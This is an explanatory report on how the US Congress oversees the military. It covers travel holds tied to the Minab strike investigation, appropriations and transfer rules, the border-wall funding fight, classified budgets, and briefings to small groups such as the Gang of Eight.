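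President Trump's remarks added to the confusion. On 17 June he said that "mistakes are made" and that he could have a report "tomorrow". A week later he said, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, including Jack Reed, gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. They noted that, if Iran's figures are right, this would be the deadliest American mistake for civilians since 1991, when US forces bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing.

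Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited sources who said that the investigation had sat with a military command for months, and that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) from Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site. The report does not appear to have been made public since the elections.

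So far the travel hold has produced little that the public or the committees can use. It may have encouraged Hegseth to show members the September footage, although he was also under pressure from the press. The hold is probably weak because the penalty is small. A Secretary who expects an investigation to damage him or the president may prefer to lose some trips, particularly if he thinks the news will fade.

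The tougher hold is also not yet law. The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 act on 22 July. A week earlier, Democrats had blocked the Senate bill, which contains the 75 percent clause, in protest against the war. This also held up their own committee's best means of getting the Minab investigation. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has described the act as "almost done", but Congress was still working on it in early December 2026. Negotiators could still strengthen, soften or delete the clause.

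### Why few legislatures can do as much

Most legislatures could not have written the travel hold, and many would not have seen the footage. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald compared legislative oversight in fifteen democracies in the Americas, Europe, East Asia and Oceania. Their 2023 article, *Some Assembly Required*, contains the detailed coding, and a book on the subject followed in 2025.

They judged each legislature by whether its members could get information, were willing to oversee, and could use what they learned to make the executive and the military take notice. A legislature needs all three at once.

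The researchers interviewed legislators and members of the armed forces. They asked the military interviewees whether they thought about parliament when making decisions, and most said no or not much. This question helps assess deterrence, which counts of hearings don't measure. Officers may understate how much they worry about politicians, but they have less reason to do so in some countries than in others, so comparing countries is still informative.

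By this measure, only the German Bundestag matches Congress. It has comparable influence over individual items in the defence budget, and a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces reports to its defence committee. In many other countries, defence committees have very small staffs and their members cannot see classified information. Chilean legislators told the researchers that they were trying to find out how much the military was spending, and were not yet trying to influence that spending.

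Saideman and colleagues found that oversight varied widely within each type of government. They had expected the type to explain the differences. For instance, a separately elected president and legislature might be natural rivals, while a British-style parliament might defer to the prime minister it keeps in office. They offer two explanations for the variation they found.

The first explanation for differences in oversight is which committees watch the armed forces and how much other work they have. Some countries have a single committee for foreign affairs and defence, where defence may come second. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since the combined committees of the French and Australian senates do more oversight than the Canadian House of Commons committee that deals only with defence. Sweden is also hard to compare because a defence commission outside parliament does some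 of the work that legislators do elsewhere.

Executive control of the committees fits their cases better. In Brazil and Chile, the president dominates the legislature and oversight is weak, even though the two are elected separately. Party discipline has the same effect in Canada and New Zealand. Oversight is strong in Britain, where ordinary members of the governing party are more willing to defy their leaders, and in Australia, where the government lacks a majority in the upper house. The researchers attribute the intermediate level of oversight in Belgium, Finland and Norway to coalition politics. A coalition party that doesn't hold the defence ministry wants enough scrutiny to avoid unwelcome surprises, but not so much that bad news damages the party itself.

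Fifteen countries are too few to separate these causes cleanly, and the ratings rest on interviews and judgement. Saideman and colleagues still give modest, sensible advice, recommending a dedicated defence committee whose members may read classified material. Most countries could create one without changing the constitution. They doubt that tightly disciplined parties would agree to give up some control over committees. They also warn that Congress itself may weaken as American legislators come to behave more like members of a disciplined party.

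### Who the House committee hears

A committee that mostly hears from generals may come to treat defence policy as a matter for generals, and the public can best see whether this is happening by looking at hearings. *Called to Testify* examines whose expertise Congress relies on by sorting the House committee's witnesses into government civilians, military officers and outside experts. Its data cover 1975–76, 1985–86, 1995–96 and every year from 2001 to 2016.

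They found a fairly even and stable balance between civilians and officers. Officers took a larger share early in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, then the civilian share grew slightly. The mix changed little when the other party took over the committee, when the president's opponents controlled Congress, or as the parties moved further apart. Among the officers, regional commanders became more common relative to members of the Joint Chiefs. This fits the greater authority that Goldwater-Nichols gave the commanders, though the number of regional and other joint commands also grew.

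A single answer at a hearing can influence defence planning. In March 2021 a senator asked Admiral Philip Davidson, the outgoing commander in the Pacific, about China. Davidson said that the threat to Taiwan could materialise "in the next six years", and defence officials began to plan around what they called the Davidson window. The director of the CIA later explained that 2027 was a date by which China's leaders wanted their forces to be ready, not a deadline for an invasion. Mark Esper, who was Secretary of Defense under Trump, has argued that regional commanders should usually testify only alongside a civilian from the Secretary's office. A civilian at Davidson's hearing might have made the same distinction immediately. But Esper's rule would also make it easier for the Pentagon to keep awkward opinions from Congress. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki told senators that occupying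 Iraq could take "several hundred thousand troops", far more than his civilian superiors were planning for, and Congress learned of the disagreement before the invasion.

### Party loyalty and the will to oversee

The witness data are reassuring about who gets invited, but they cannot show what members ask. General Martin Dempsey, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that Senate oversight of senior officers was "kinder" when the president's party controlled the Senate and more contentious when it didn't. A committee can call the same Secretary and the same general every spring, and either support their case or challenge it depending on who chairs the committee.

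Party loyalty alone does not explain the record of 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, yet the fiscal 2026 act and the Senate committee's new bill both put holds on a Republican Secretary's travel. The committee approved its bill 18 to 9. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. Members of both parties dislike it when the executive ignores their deadlines.

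Members agree much less about the war with Iran itself. The Senate committee voted 14 to 13 against an amendment that would have barred military spending on operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them. The July letter demanding the Minab findings came from Democrats. Later that month the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that by supporting the bill Democrats would be "de facto supporting this war".

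That close vote is weaker evidence of a breakdown than it looks. The House's first version of the bill has become partisan in recent years, but the compromise with the Senate usually wins support from both parties. In 2023, for example, the House passed its own version by 219 to 210 and the final act by 310 to 118. Senate Democrats' refusal to let the Senate bill proceed is more worrying for the committees. If the minority comes to see the NDAA as a vote on the president's wars, it will no longer be a bill that everyone expects to pass, and the committees will lose the leverage that this expectation gives them.

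The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will change who decides what to investigate. Smith is seeking to chair the House committee again, according to *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (Sampson, 2026). The day after the election, he set out an agenda in *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026). He wants senior Pentagon officials to testify in public more often. He also wants to revive a subcommittee for oversight and investigations, since none of the current seven subcommittees replaces it. His listed subjects include the Iran war, the boat strikes, troop deployments in American cities, favouritism in contracts and the removal of officers for their loyalties.

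A standing investigations subcommittee would carry out the routine inspections that committees tend to neglect between scandals, and its staff could pursue a missing document for two years rather than only while it was in the news. A Democratic majority could also issue subpoenas, which the minority could not. But Smith already has a view of the people he would investigate. Popli (2026) reported in *Why a Top House Democrat Now Supports Impeaching Trump and Hegseth*, two days before the announcement, that Smith had been wary of impeachment in May but now supported it.

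That gives Smith a strong motive to investigate, and it gives Republicans a reason to dismiss whatever he finds. Goldwater and Nunn could overrule a Secretary because each won over his own party. A Democratic House can hold hearings and publish evidence by itself, but to turn its findings into law it will need the Senate's agreement and either the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

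## Control of military money

The US Constitution bars the government from drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, so the armed forces need both chambers of Congress to agree on new money every year. The House that convenes in January 2027 can refuse to pass a spending bill, though it cannot make law alone.

### From request to payment

The fiscal 2026 budget shows how military spending is approved and how long approval can take. The White House released its request in stages in May and June 2025. The House passed a bill in July, and the Senate's appropriations committee approved a different one that the full Senate never took up. The fiscal year began on 1 October with no law in place, and the Pentagon went through a 42-day shutdown, a stopgap law and a second, shorter shutdown. On 3 February 2026, a third of the way through the fiscal year, President Trump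 signed the full-year act, worth $839.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

Stopgap laws mostly continue the previous year's funding. The one for fiscal 2026 barred the Pentagon from starting new research programmes or speeding up production. Fiscal 2027 also began with a stopgap, which runs to 11 December 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026).

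Once the president signs an appropriation, the White House budget office releases the money in portions, and the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, distributes it to the services. The navy commits money when it signs a contract, but the Treasury may not pay the bill until years later.

Each appropriation specifies an account, a purpose and an amount, and many set an expiry date. The fiscal 2027 bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) gives the navy $25.5 billion for aircraft, which it must commit by 30 September 2029. Most weapons money lasts three years, research money two and shipbuilding money five. Money for pay and operations generally lasts one year, and the services may commit no more than a fifth of one-year money in the last two months, which discourages a rush to spend it before it expires. After an account expires, the Pentagon has five more years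 to pay for earlier commitments but cannot make new ones.

An old statute requires agencies to spend money only on the purposes Congress provided it for. The nineteenth-century Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than an account holds, or to commit money before Congress has provided it. Officials who break the act can lose their jobs, and those who do so knowingly and wilfully can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under it.

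Violations of military spending law can go unpunished. In 2014, for example, the Pentagon exchanged five Taliban prisoners held at Guantánamo Bay for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that its funding law required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded that the Pentagon had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending $988,400 on the exchange. The administration maintained that it had acted lawfully, and no official faced a penalty.

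An 1861 law makes an exception for the military, letting the services run up bills for food, fuel, clothing, quarters, transport and medical supplies without an appropriation. All these controls also depend on the Pentagon being able to account for its money, which its failed audits put in doubt.

### Moving money after Congress has voted it

The Pentagon plans its budget more than two years ahead, so it often needs to change how it spends the money. It can move money within one account, for example from destroyers to an aircraft carrier, which is called a reprogramming. Moving money between accounts, for example from navy aircraft to navy research, is called a transfer, and the Pentagon needs a law that permits it. In *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*, McGarry (2020) counted 2,233 published moves of both kinds between fiscal 1999 and 2019, excluding the smallest. The Pentagon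 classed 581 of them as needing prior approval from congressional committees.

The Pentagon needs approval from the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress for some budget changes. The chair and senior minority member of each of the four committees must agree. For weapons and research, the Pentagon needs approval to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever is less. For pay and operations, the limit is $15 million. The Pentagon also needs approval to start a programme, end a weapons or research project, change an item in which Congress has declared a special interest, or use its general transfer authority.

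| Rule | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers stay under a yearly ceiling | Annual appropriation act | Law |
| Money moves only to higher-priority, unforeseen military needs, and never to an item Congress has denied | Permanent statute and annual act | Law |
| The Pentagon tells Congress promptly about each transfer | Permanent statute and annual act | Law |
| No money moves until the Pentagon has reported its starting figures, except in an emergency | Annual act | Law |
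| The four committees approve large or sensitive moves in advance | Pentagon regulation and agreement with the committees | Custom |
| The $15 million and 20 percent thresholds | Statements accompanying the annual act | Custom |

The Department of War's *Execution Flexibilities for the Department of Defense Appropriations* describes advance approval of transfers as an "understanding" with the committees and notes that the law requires only prompt notice.

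The custom of seeking committee approval for changes in military spending grew out of a wartime agreement that the navy would consult two committees before buying land. In 1960 the air force tried to buy extra JetStar aircraft without permission, and the following year the chairman of the House's defence appropriations subcommittee asked the new Secretary of Defense to seek approval for such changes. Congress probably could not turn the custom into law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee's letter does not meet that requirement. The committees instead enforce the custom through their power to write the Pentagon's next budget.

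### One request, worked through

In its *Reprogramming Action* for March 2026, the Department of War asked to add $44.057 million to Long Range Kill Chains, a Space Force research programme. Congress had cancelled $82 million of the programme's money, but only $37.943 million remained unspent when senators first proposed the cut in July 2025. The Pentagon had to take the difference from other programmes to hand back the full amount.

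Twenty percent of the programme's $244.121 million budget line was about $48.8 million, so the lower limit of $15 million applied. The request was almost three times that limit. The programme was also an item of special interest to Congress, so moving even a much smaller sum would have needed approval.

In such cases, the comptroller sends the committees a form showing which programmes would gain or lose money. Committee leaders can approve the request, refuse it or change the amounts. Here, approval would raise the budget line to $288.178 million on paper, although the extra money was included only to be returned.

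The Pentagon usually sends monthly requests to move money, and must submit any that bundle many moves by the end of June. The 2026 bundle was 47 pages long and proposed moving about $4.3 billion, according to Breaking Defense. The ceiling on general transfers was $8 billion in fiscal 2025. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would cut it to $3 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the money in the bill. Moves within an account and transfers between the services' pay accounts do not count towards the ceiling.

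### The border wall

In early 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. He signed the bill and declared a national emergency on the same day.

In March the Pentagon told the committees that it was moving $1 billion into an account for fighting drug smuggling, which a separate law allowed it to spend on fences. Adam Smith, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Pete Visclosky, head of the House's defence appropriations subcommittee, both refused to approve the transfer, but the Pentagon had not asked for their approval and went ahead. McGarry found that the transfer met the Pentagon's own criteria for advance approval, but that officials had filed it under a label they had not used since at least 1999. Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense, told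 Smith's committee that officials had weighed the risk of losing the privilege of moving money.

By February 2020 the Pentagon had used an anti-drug law to move $6.3 billion to the border wall with Mexico. It took another $3.6 billion from military construction projects under an emergency power. The $9.9 billion total was about seven times what Congress had provided for the wall in 2019. Some Republicans also objected, including Mac Thornberry, the party's senior member on the House Armed Services Committee.

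Several states and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over the transfer of Pentagon money to the border wall. The transfer statute bars the Pentagon from moving money to an item that Congress has denied, and a federal appeals court ruled in June 2020 that Congress had denied money for the wall. The dissenting judge thought that only a denial within the Pentagon's own budget process counted. Construction continued because the Supreme Court had already suspended an order to stop it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). President Biden halted the work in January 2021, and the Supreme Court later set the appeals court's ruling aside without deciding whether the transfers were lawful. Department of War papers from 2026 show a transfer of $4.26 million to manage the termination of 13 barrier contracts.

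The House tried to punish the Pentagon by cutting the limit on its transfers between accounts from $6 billion to $1.5 billion, but the final act for fiscal 2020 kept the limit at $6 billion. Robert Hale, a former comptroller, had warned that restricting these powers would "significantly harm" the department's ability to manage its money. The committees did lower the thresholds above which the Pentagon needs advance approval to move funds for weapons purchases and operations. The new threshold was $10 million, which already applied to pay and research. In 2024 the committees raised all four thresholds to $15 million.

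A less noticed change in the defence authorization for fiscal 2021 did more. It capped the emergency construction power at $500 million, of which no more than $100 million can go to projects inside the United States. Trump cited this limit when he vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode the veto. A president who used that power for a wall today could take at most $100 million instead of $3.6 billion. But more of the wall money came through the anti-drug route, which is still limited mainly by the transfer ceiling that Congress sets each year.

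### Paying the troops during a shutdown

In October 2025 the Pentagon again used money for a purpose other than the one Congress had set, but this time few people wanted to object. Military pay comes from one-year accounts, which had expired on 30 September. With the government shut down and a payday due on 15 October, Trump ordered Hegseth to find the money. The Pentagon identified about $8 billion in unspent research funds and used them to pay the troops. For the next payday, officials drew on research and weapons accounts and on $2.5 billion from a law passed that summer.

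The Pentagon had $382.4 billion from earlier years at the start of the shutdown, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that money was available for the purposes Congress had specified, such as research, shipbuilding and construction. Trump's written order told Hegseth to use funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay. This justification is weak because soldiers work on almost everything the Pentagon does. If that connection were enough, nearly any military account could pay them, and the separate accounts would do little to limit how the money is used. Before the 2013 shutdown, Congress dealt with the same problem by passing a law to pay the troops.

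No court ruled on the payments. Soldiers who had received their wages had no reason to sue, and few politicians wanted to argue that they should have gone unpaid. Paying them also weakened Congress's bargaining position, because an approaching military payday is one of the strongest pressures on both parties to end a shutdown.

### A five-year fund and an unbudgeted war

The law that supplied the $2.5 billion was an unusual way to fund the military. Congress passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority. It gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion, available until September 2029, and left how much would be spent each year to later spending plans. Congress therefore gave up some of the control it gets from making the Pentagon ask for money each year.

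The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of its earlier reconciliation money after almost a year. The administration wants another $350 billion through reconciliation for fiscal 2027. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, the Senate bill would instead put into the annual budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money.

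The Iran war began less than four weeks after Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act, so Congress had not budgeted for it. The Pentagon paid for the fighting from its annual operations and maintenance accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military leaders say Iran war costs could lead to cuts*. Those accounts also fund training and repairs. In March the department floated a $200 billion request, but Congress did not receive a formal request, for $67.1 billion, until 24 June. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that lawmakers had been pressing for the request for months.

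By then Congress was being asked to fund a war already under way. Hegseth put the cost at $37.5 billion in July, up from an earlier estimate of $29 billion, according to PBS News. Park calculated in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* that direct war costs made up only about half of the Pentagon's share of the request. Members who wanted to fund the war therefore had to consider a lot of other spending with it. Several appropriators reportedly asked for more detail at a closed hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request*.

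Three weeks after the Pentagon asked to move $4.3 billion, Congress had not acted, and the services were limiting or cancelling exercises, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The delay affected the readiness of units at home more than the war itself. The House Appropriations Committee could have restricted funding for the war directly, but its Republican majority defeated an amendment to bar spending on operations in Iran unless Congress authorised them, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

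### Secret budgets

Some military and intelligence spending appears in public only as part of a larger total. The appropriations committees list the details in a classified annex, which covers the CIA, the National Security Agency, the agency that runs spy satellites and the armed services' intelligence branches. Most of this money is in ordinary military accounts, so a published figure for air force purchases may include items largely unrelated to that service. The House bill for fiscal 2027 gives the annex's spending tables the same legal force as if they were printed in the act.

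In July, the Department of War (2026) published a form moving $16.1 million from research to operations and $7.716 million from operations to procurement. The form labels each item "Classified Program" without further explanation, so an outside reader can check that the sums balance at $23.816 million but cannot tell what the money buys.

The U.S. government publishes two totals for intelligence spending each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for agencies and projects that serve the whole government, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. In fiscal 2024 they received $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, or $106.3 billion together. The requests for fiscal 2026 were $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion. These totals show whether spending is rising, but not whether a particular satellite is worth its cost.

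William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, argued in court that a 1949 law letting the CIA keep its spending secret violated the government's constitutional duty to publish a regular account of all public money. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had no standing, or right to bring the case, because he had suffered no harm that set him apart from other taxpayers. The Court did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and thought this suggested that the Constitution left the matter to Congress and the voters. But voters cannot easily correct a budget they cannot see, so in practice oversight falls to the few legislators and staff who can read its classified annex.

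### Ending a programme and steering a war

Congress can stop a programme it can identify by cutting off its money. In 2003 it ended Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. The public law closed the office that ran the project, but a classified annex allowed some of the project's tools to continue for foreign intelligence. Reporters later traced parts of the work to the National Security Agency. Congress had agreed to this exception, but the public could not have learned its extent from the law.

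Spending bans can also restrict conduct when the prohibited act is easy to see and can wait. Since fiscal 2011, Congress has barred the Pentagon from spending money to bring Guantánamo prisoners to the United States. Officials cannot easily make such a transfer in secret, and the ban helped defeat President Obama's plan to close the prison.

Wars are much harder to control through funding. One chamber can refuse new money, but Congress can forbid the use of money already approved only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a ban on funds for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. He accepted a cut-off date of 15 August only after members threatened to attach the ban to other bills that the government needed to stay open. The bombing stopped on that date, but American combat troops had already left Vietnam.

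Even a Congress willing to go that far would struggle to influence how the military fights. Budget accounts divide money by what it buys, such as fuel, missiles or pay, and the same fuel can carry a ship to an exercise or to a war. The navy had already bought the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab, and cutting next year's missile budget would not have made anyone check the target again. Congress could pay for more analysts to review targets, but it would need the investigation's findings to know whether a shortage of analysts caused the mistake. Its members have been seeking those findings since at least June.

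## Oversight of classified programmes by small groups of legislators

When a military or intelligence programme is secret, a few members of the US Congress learn about it on behalf of more than five hundred others. In return for their promise of secrecy, the executive branch is supposed to tell them things it would not tell Congress as a whole. Everyone else has to trust that these members understand what they hear and can act on it without breaking their promise.

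### From private briefings to permanent committees

Before the mid-1970s, the CIA dealt informally with a handful of senior legislators. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes the agency's briefings as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee chairmen, the senior members of the minority party and one or two senior staff. One of these legislators was Senator John Stennis, who did not want to know about the agency's operations.

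The arrangement collapsed after a newspaper reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans in the United States. A month later the Senate set up an investigative committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. By the spring of 1976 the Church Committee had interviewed about 800 people and reviewed 110,000 documents. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders, and that the FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had for decades collected copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country.

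The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress partly reversed course in 1980 with a law that let the president limit advance notice of especially sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight (Congressional Research Service, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*).

In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to inform Congress, not even a small group of its members. Congress found out ten months later from press reports. It tightened the rules on covert action in 1991, and those rules still apply.

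### Who learns what, and when

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first sign a finding, a document stating that the action is necessary for foreign policy and important to national security. The finding must name the agencies taking part and cannot approve past actions. The president must normally send it to both congressional intelligence committees before the action begins.

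In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the US president may disclose a covert action finding only to the Gang of Eight: the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The president must give those eight written reasons and give the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons, and can repeat the second option any number of times. The president can also give no advance notice, provided that he explains the delay and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", a term Congress never defined.

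A section of the U.S. Code governs special access programmes, which limit who may know about them more tightly than classification alone would. The Pentagon can't start one until 30 days after notifying the defence committees. It also had to send them yearly reports on costs and milestones, but that duty ended in December 2021, according to a note in the code. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including certain details in a report would harm national security, he can waive the requirement to include them and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The defence committees are the House and Senate armed services committees, appropriations committees and appropriations subcommittees on defence, so at most 12 legislators receive the details of these "waived" programmes.

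| What is secret | Who learns of it | When | Form | Staff and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts | Written finding | Cleared committee staff normally take part |
| Especially sensitive covert action | Gang of Eight | Before it starts, unless the president delays | Written finding and reasons | Law silent; practice varies |
| Other sensitive intelligence work | The four leaders of the intelligence committees, by custom | No fixed time | Usually oral | Custom; sometimes a few senior staff |
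| Special access program | Defence committees | 30 days before it starts | Notice | Law silent |
| Details of a "waived" program | Up to 12 leaders of the defence committees | No separate deadline | Law sets none | Law silent |
| Military raid to kill or capture a particular person | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Written notice | Law silent |

The law has few rules on staff and notes, so the executive branch has a lot of influence over whether a legislator can get help.

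The Pentagon can also change which legislators are told about an activity by relabelling it. "Traditional military activities" are exempt from the covert action rules, and the Pentagon puts secret reconnaissance for a possible future operation in that category. In a 2009 report, House members complained that the department used this label for intelligence work with only the "slightest nexus" to a distant operation, so that the intelligence committees often never saw it. But Congress itself classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities in 2018, partly to free them from the stricter oversight of covert action.

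### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The US Congress once gave a small group of legislators far more power over a classified programme than such groups have today. In 1946 it created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the nuclear programme and an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. The joint committee also controlled all legislation on nuclear power and weapons, and it saw restricted data that other committees could not. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with authority over legislation.

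One admirer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with almost every advance in civilian nuclear power. Members who measured success by what the committee helped to build had little reason to ask whether a reactor was safe or whether the country had enough bombs. Critics complained that members had become champions of the industry, and POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3* argues that the committee blurred the line between legislative and executive authority.

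The U.S. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a monopoly on information, so other legislators could not check its judgement. White House files from 1974 at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library record that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters. In 1977 Congress repealed the committee's powers and gave the right to be informed to several ordinary committees.

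The 9/11 Commission suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt it. The committee's record shows that a small group can keep secrets and still have great power over an agency. It gives less reason to expect that such a group will remain independent of the programme it oversees.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a court order, and to collect records of other communications in bulk. Three weeks later officials briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees. A year after the programme began, 31 of the 35 members of those committees still knew nothing about it, although they were investigating the September 2001 attacks. The NSA's director told them at a public hearing that the country should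 discuss where to draw the line between security and liberty, which the president had already moved by authorising the programme.

These figures come from *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), a memo based partly on the recollections of Rockefeller and his staff. Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, became vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. After his second briefing on the programme, on 17 July, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel.

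Cheney did not reply, and Rockefeller put a copy of his letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. He could not have told the rest of the committee without breaking the terms of the briefing. He could have exposed the programme in a Senate speech, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. But the Senate could have punished him, and he would have lost access to other secrets. He could also have tried to cut the programme's funding, but he could not have explained to most of his colleagues what they were voting on.

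The Washington Times (2005) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, who had attended the same briefing as Rockefeller, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned. The letter is good evidence that Rockefeller had doubts in 2003, but weaker evidence that he did everything he could about them.

Government lawyers had more effect than the legislators. In March 2004 Acting Attorney General James Comey refused to certify that part of the programme was legal, and senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. On 10 March the administration briefed the whole Gang of Eight for the first time. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, the agency's director decided the next day to continue, partly because he took the legislators' reaction as support. Bush ended the disputed collection of internet records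 on 19 March, and the government later resumed it with a court's approval. The lawyers had been able to study the programme's legal basis for months and could refuse to certify it, while the legislators had only a briefing.

The legal basis for not informing the full committees was also doubtful. The Gang of Eight rule applies to covert action, which by definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. In 2010 Congress required the executive branch to give the intelligence committees, on request, the legal basis for a covert action, and added the 180-day review. Neither change guarantees that one of the eight can bring a lawyer to a briefing.

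### What the Senate learned about CIA interrogation

The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002 and briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee the following month. Someone on the House side questioned whether the methods were legal, but the CIA deleted this from its record of the meeting. When Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate committee, asked for more information, CIA officials discussed by email how to get "off the hook on the cheap" and never answered him, as Adler and colleagues recount.

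Unlike the surveillance briefings, some of these briefings included senior staff, but their presence was of limited help because the information was wrong. In March 2005 Rockefeller took seven pages of notes while Jose Rodriguez, a senior CIA official, described the programme. Rodriguez did not disclose that the agency had videotaped some interrogations, even though Rockefeller asked about taping. About six months later Rodriguez ordered the tapes destroyed. The committee's Democrats asked for an investigation that month, but Roberts and Cheney opposed it.

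The US Senate Intelligence Committee learned much more about the CIA's detention and interrogation programme once it could read the agency's own files. News that the CIA had destroyed interrogation videotapes prompted a first staff review, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole programme. Over several years its staff went through more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. The full study ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of some 500 pages in December 2014.

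The staff compared what CIA officials had told their overseers with what they had written to one another. The CIA had said it held fewer than 100 prisoners, but the staff counted 119, of whom at least 26 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. The staff also checked 20 of the CIA's most prominent examples of plots foiled or terrorists caught through harsh interrogation against the records. They concluded that all 20 were wrong in some fundamental respect, for example because the CIA already had the information from another source.

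The CIA admitted mistakes but disputed much of this, insisting that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence. Republicans on the committee withdrew from the study in 2009 and later criticised the staff for not interviewing the officials involved. A criminal investigation had made such interviews difficult, but their absence is still a weakness, because documents are better evidence of whether a briefing was accurate than of whether the briefer was lying or had also been misled.

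The CIA also interfered with the work. The staff had to read the files on computers in a building the agency controlled, and the CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the Senate's side of the system. The study still helped to bring about a provision in the defence authorization for fiscal 2016 that limited all American interrogators, including the CIA's, to methods in the army's published manual. But the study came too late to protect the prisoners, since the CIA had finished most of its harsh interrogations by the end of 2004.

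### Advance notice in Venezuela and Iran

In early November 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told legislators at a classified briefing that the United States had no legal authority to invade Venezuela and remove its president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the Senate rejected a measure that would have blocked an attack. After American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, Rubio said officials had been planning the operation for months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026). Democrats accused him of lying. Rubio replied that the raid was a law enforcement operation, not an invasion.

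Nobody in Congress appears to have had advance notice. The Washington Times (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson got his first call at 4 a.m. Rubio tried and failed to reach Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, after the raid had begun. Key members received written notice late that morning, and officials briefed about 16 congressional leaders two days later.

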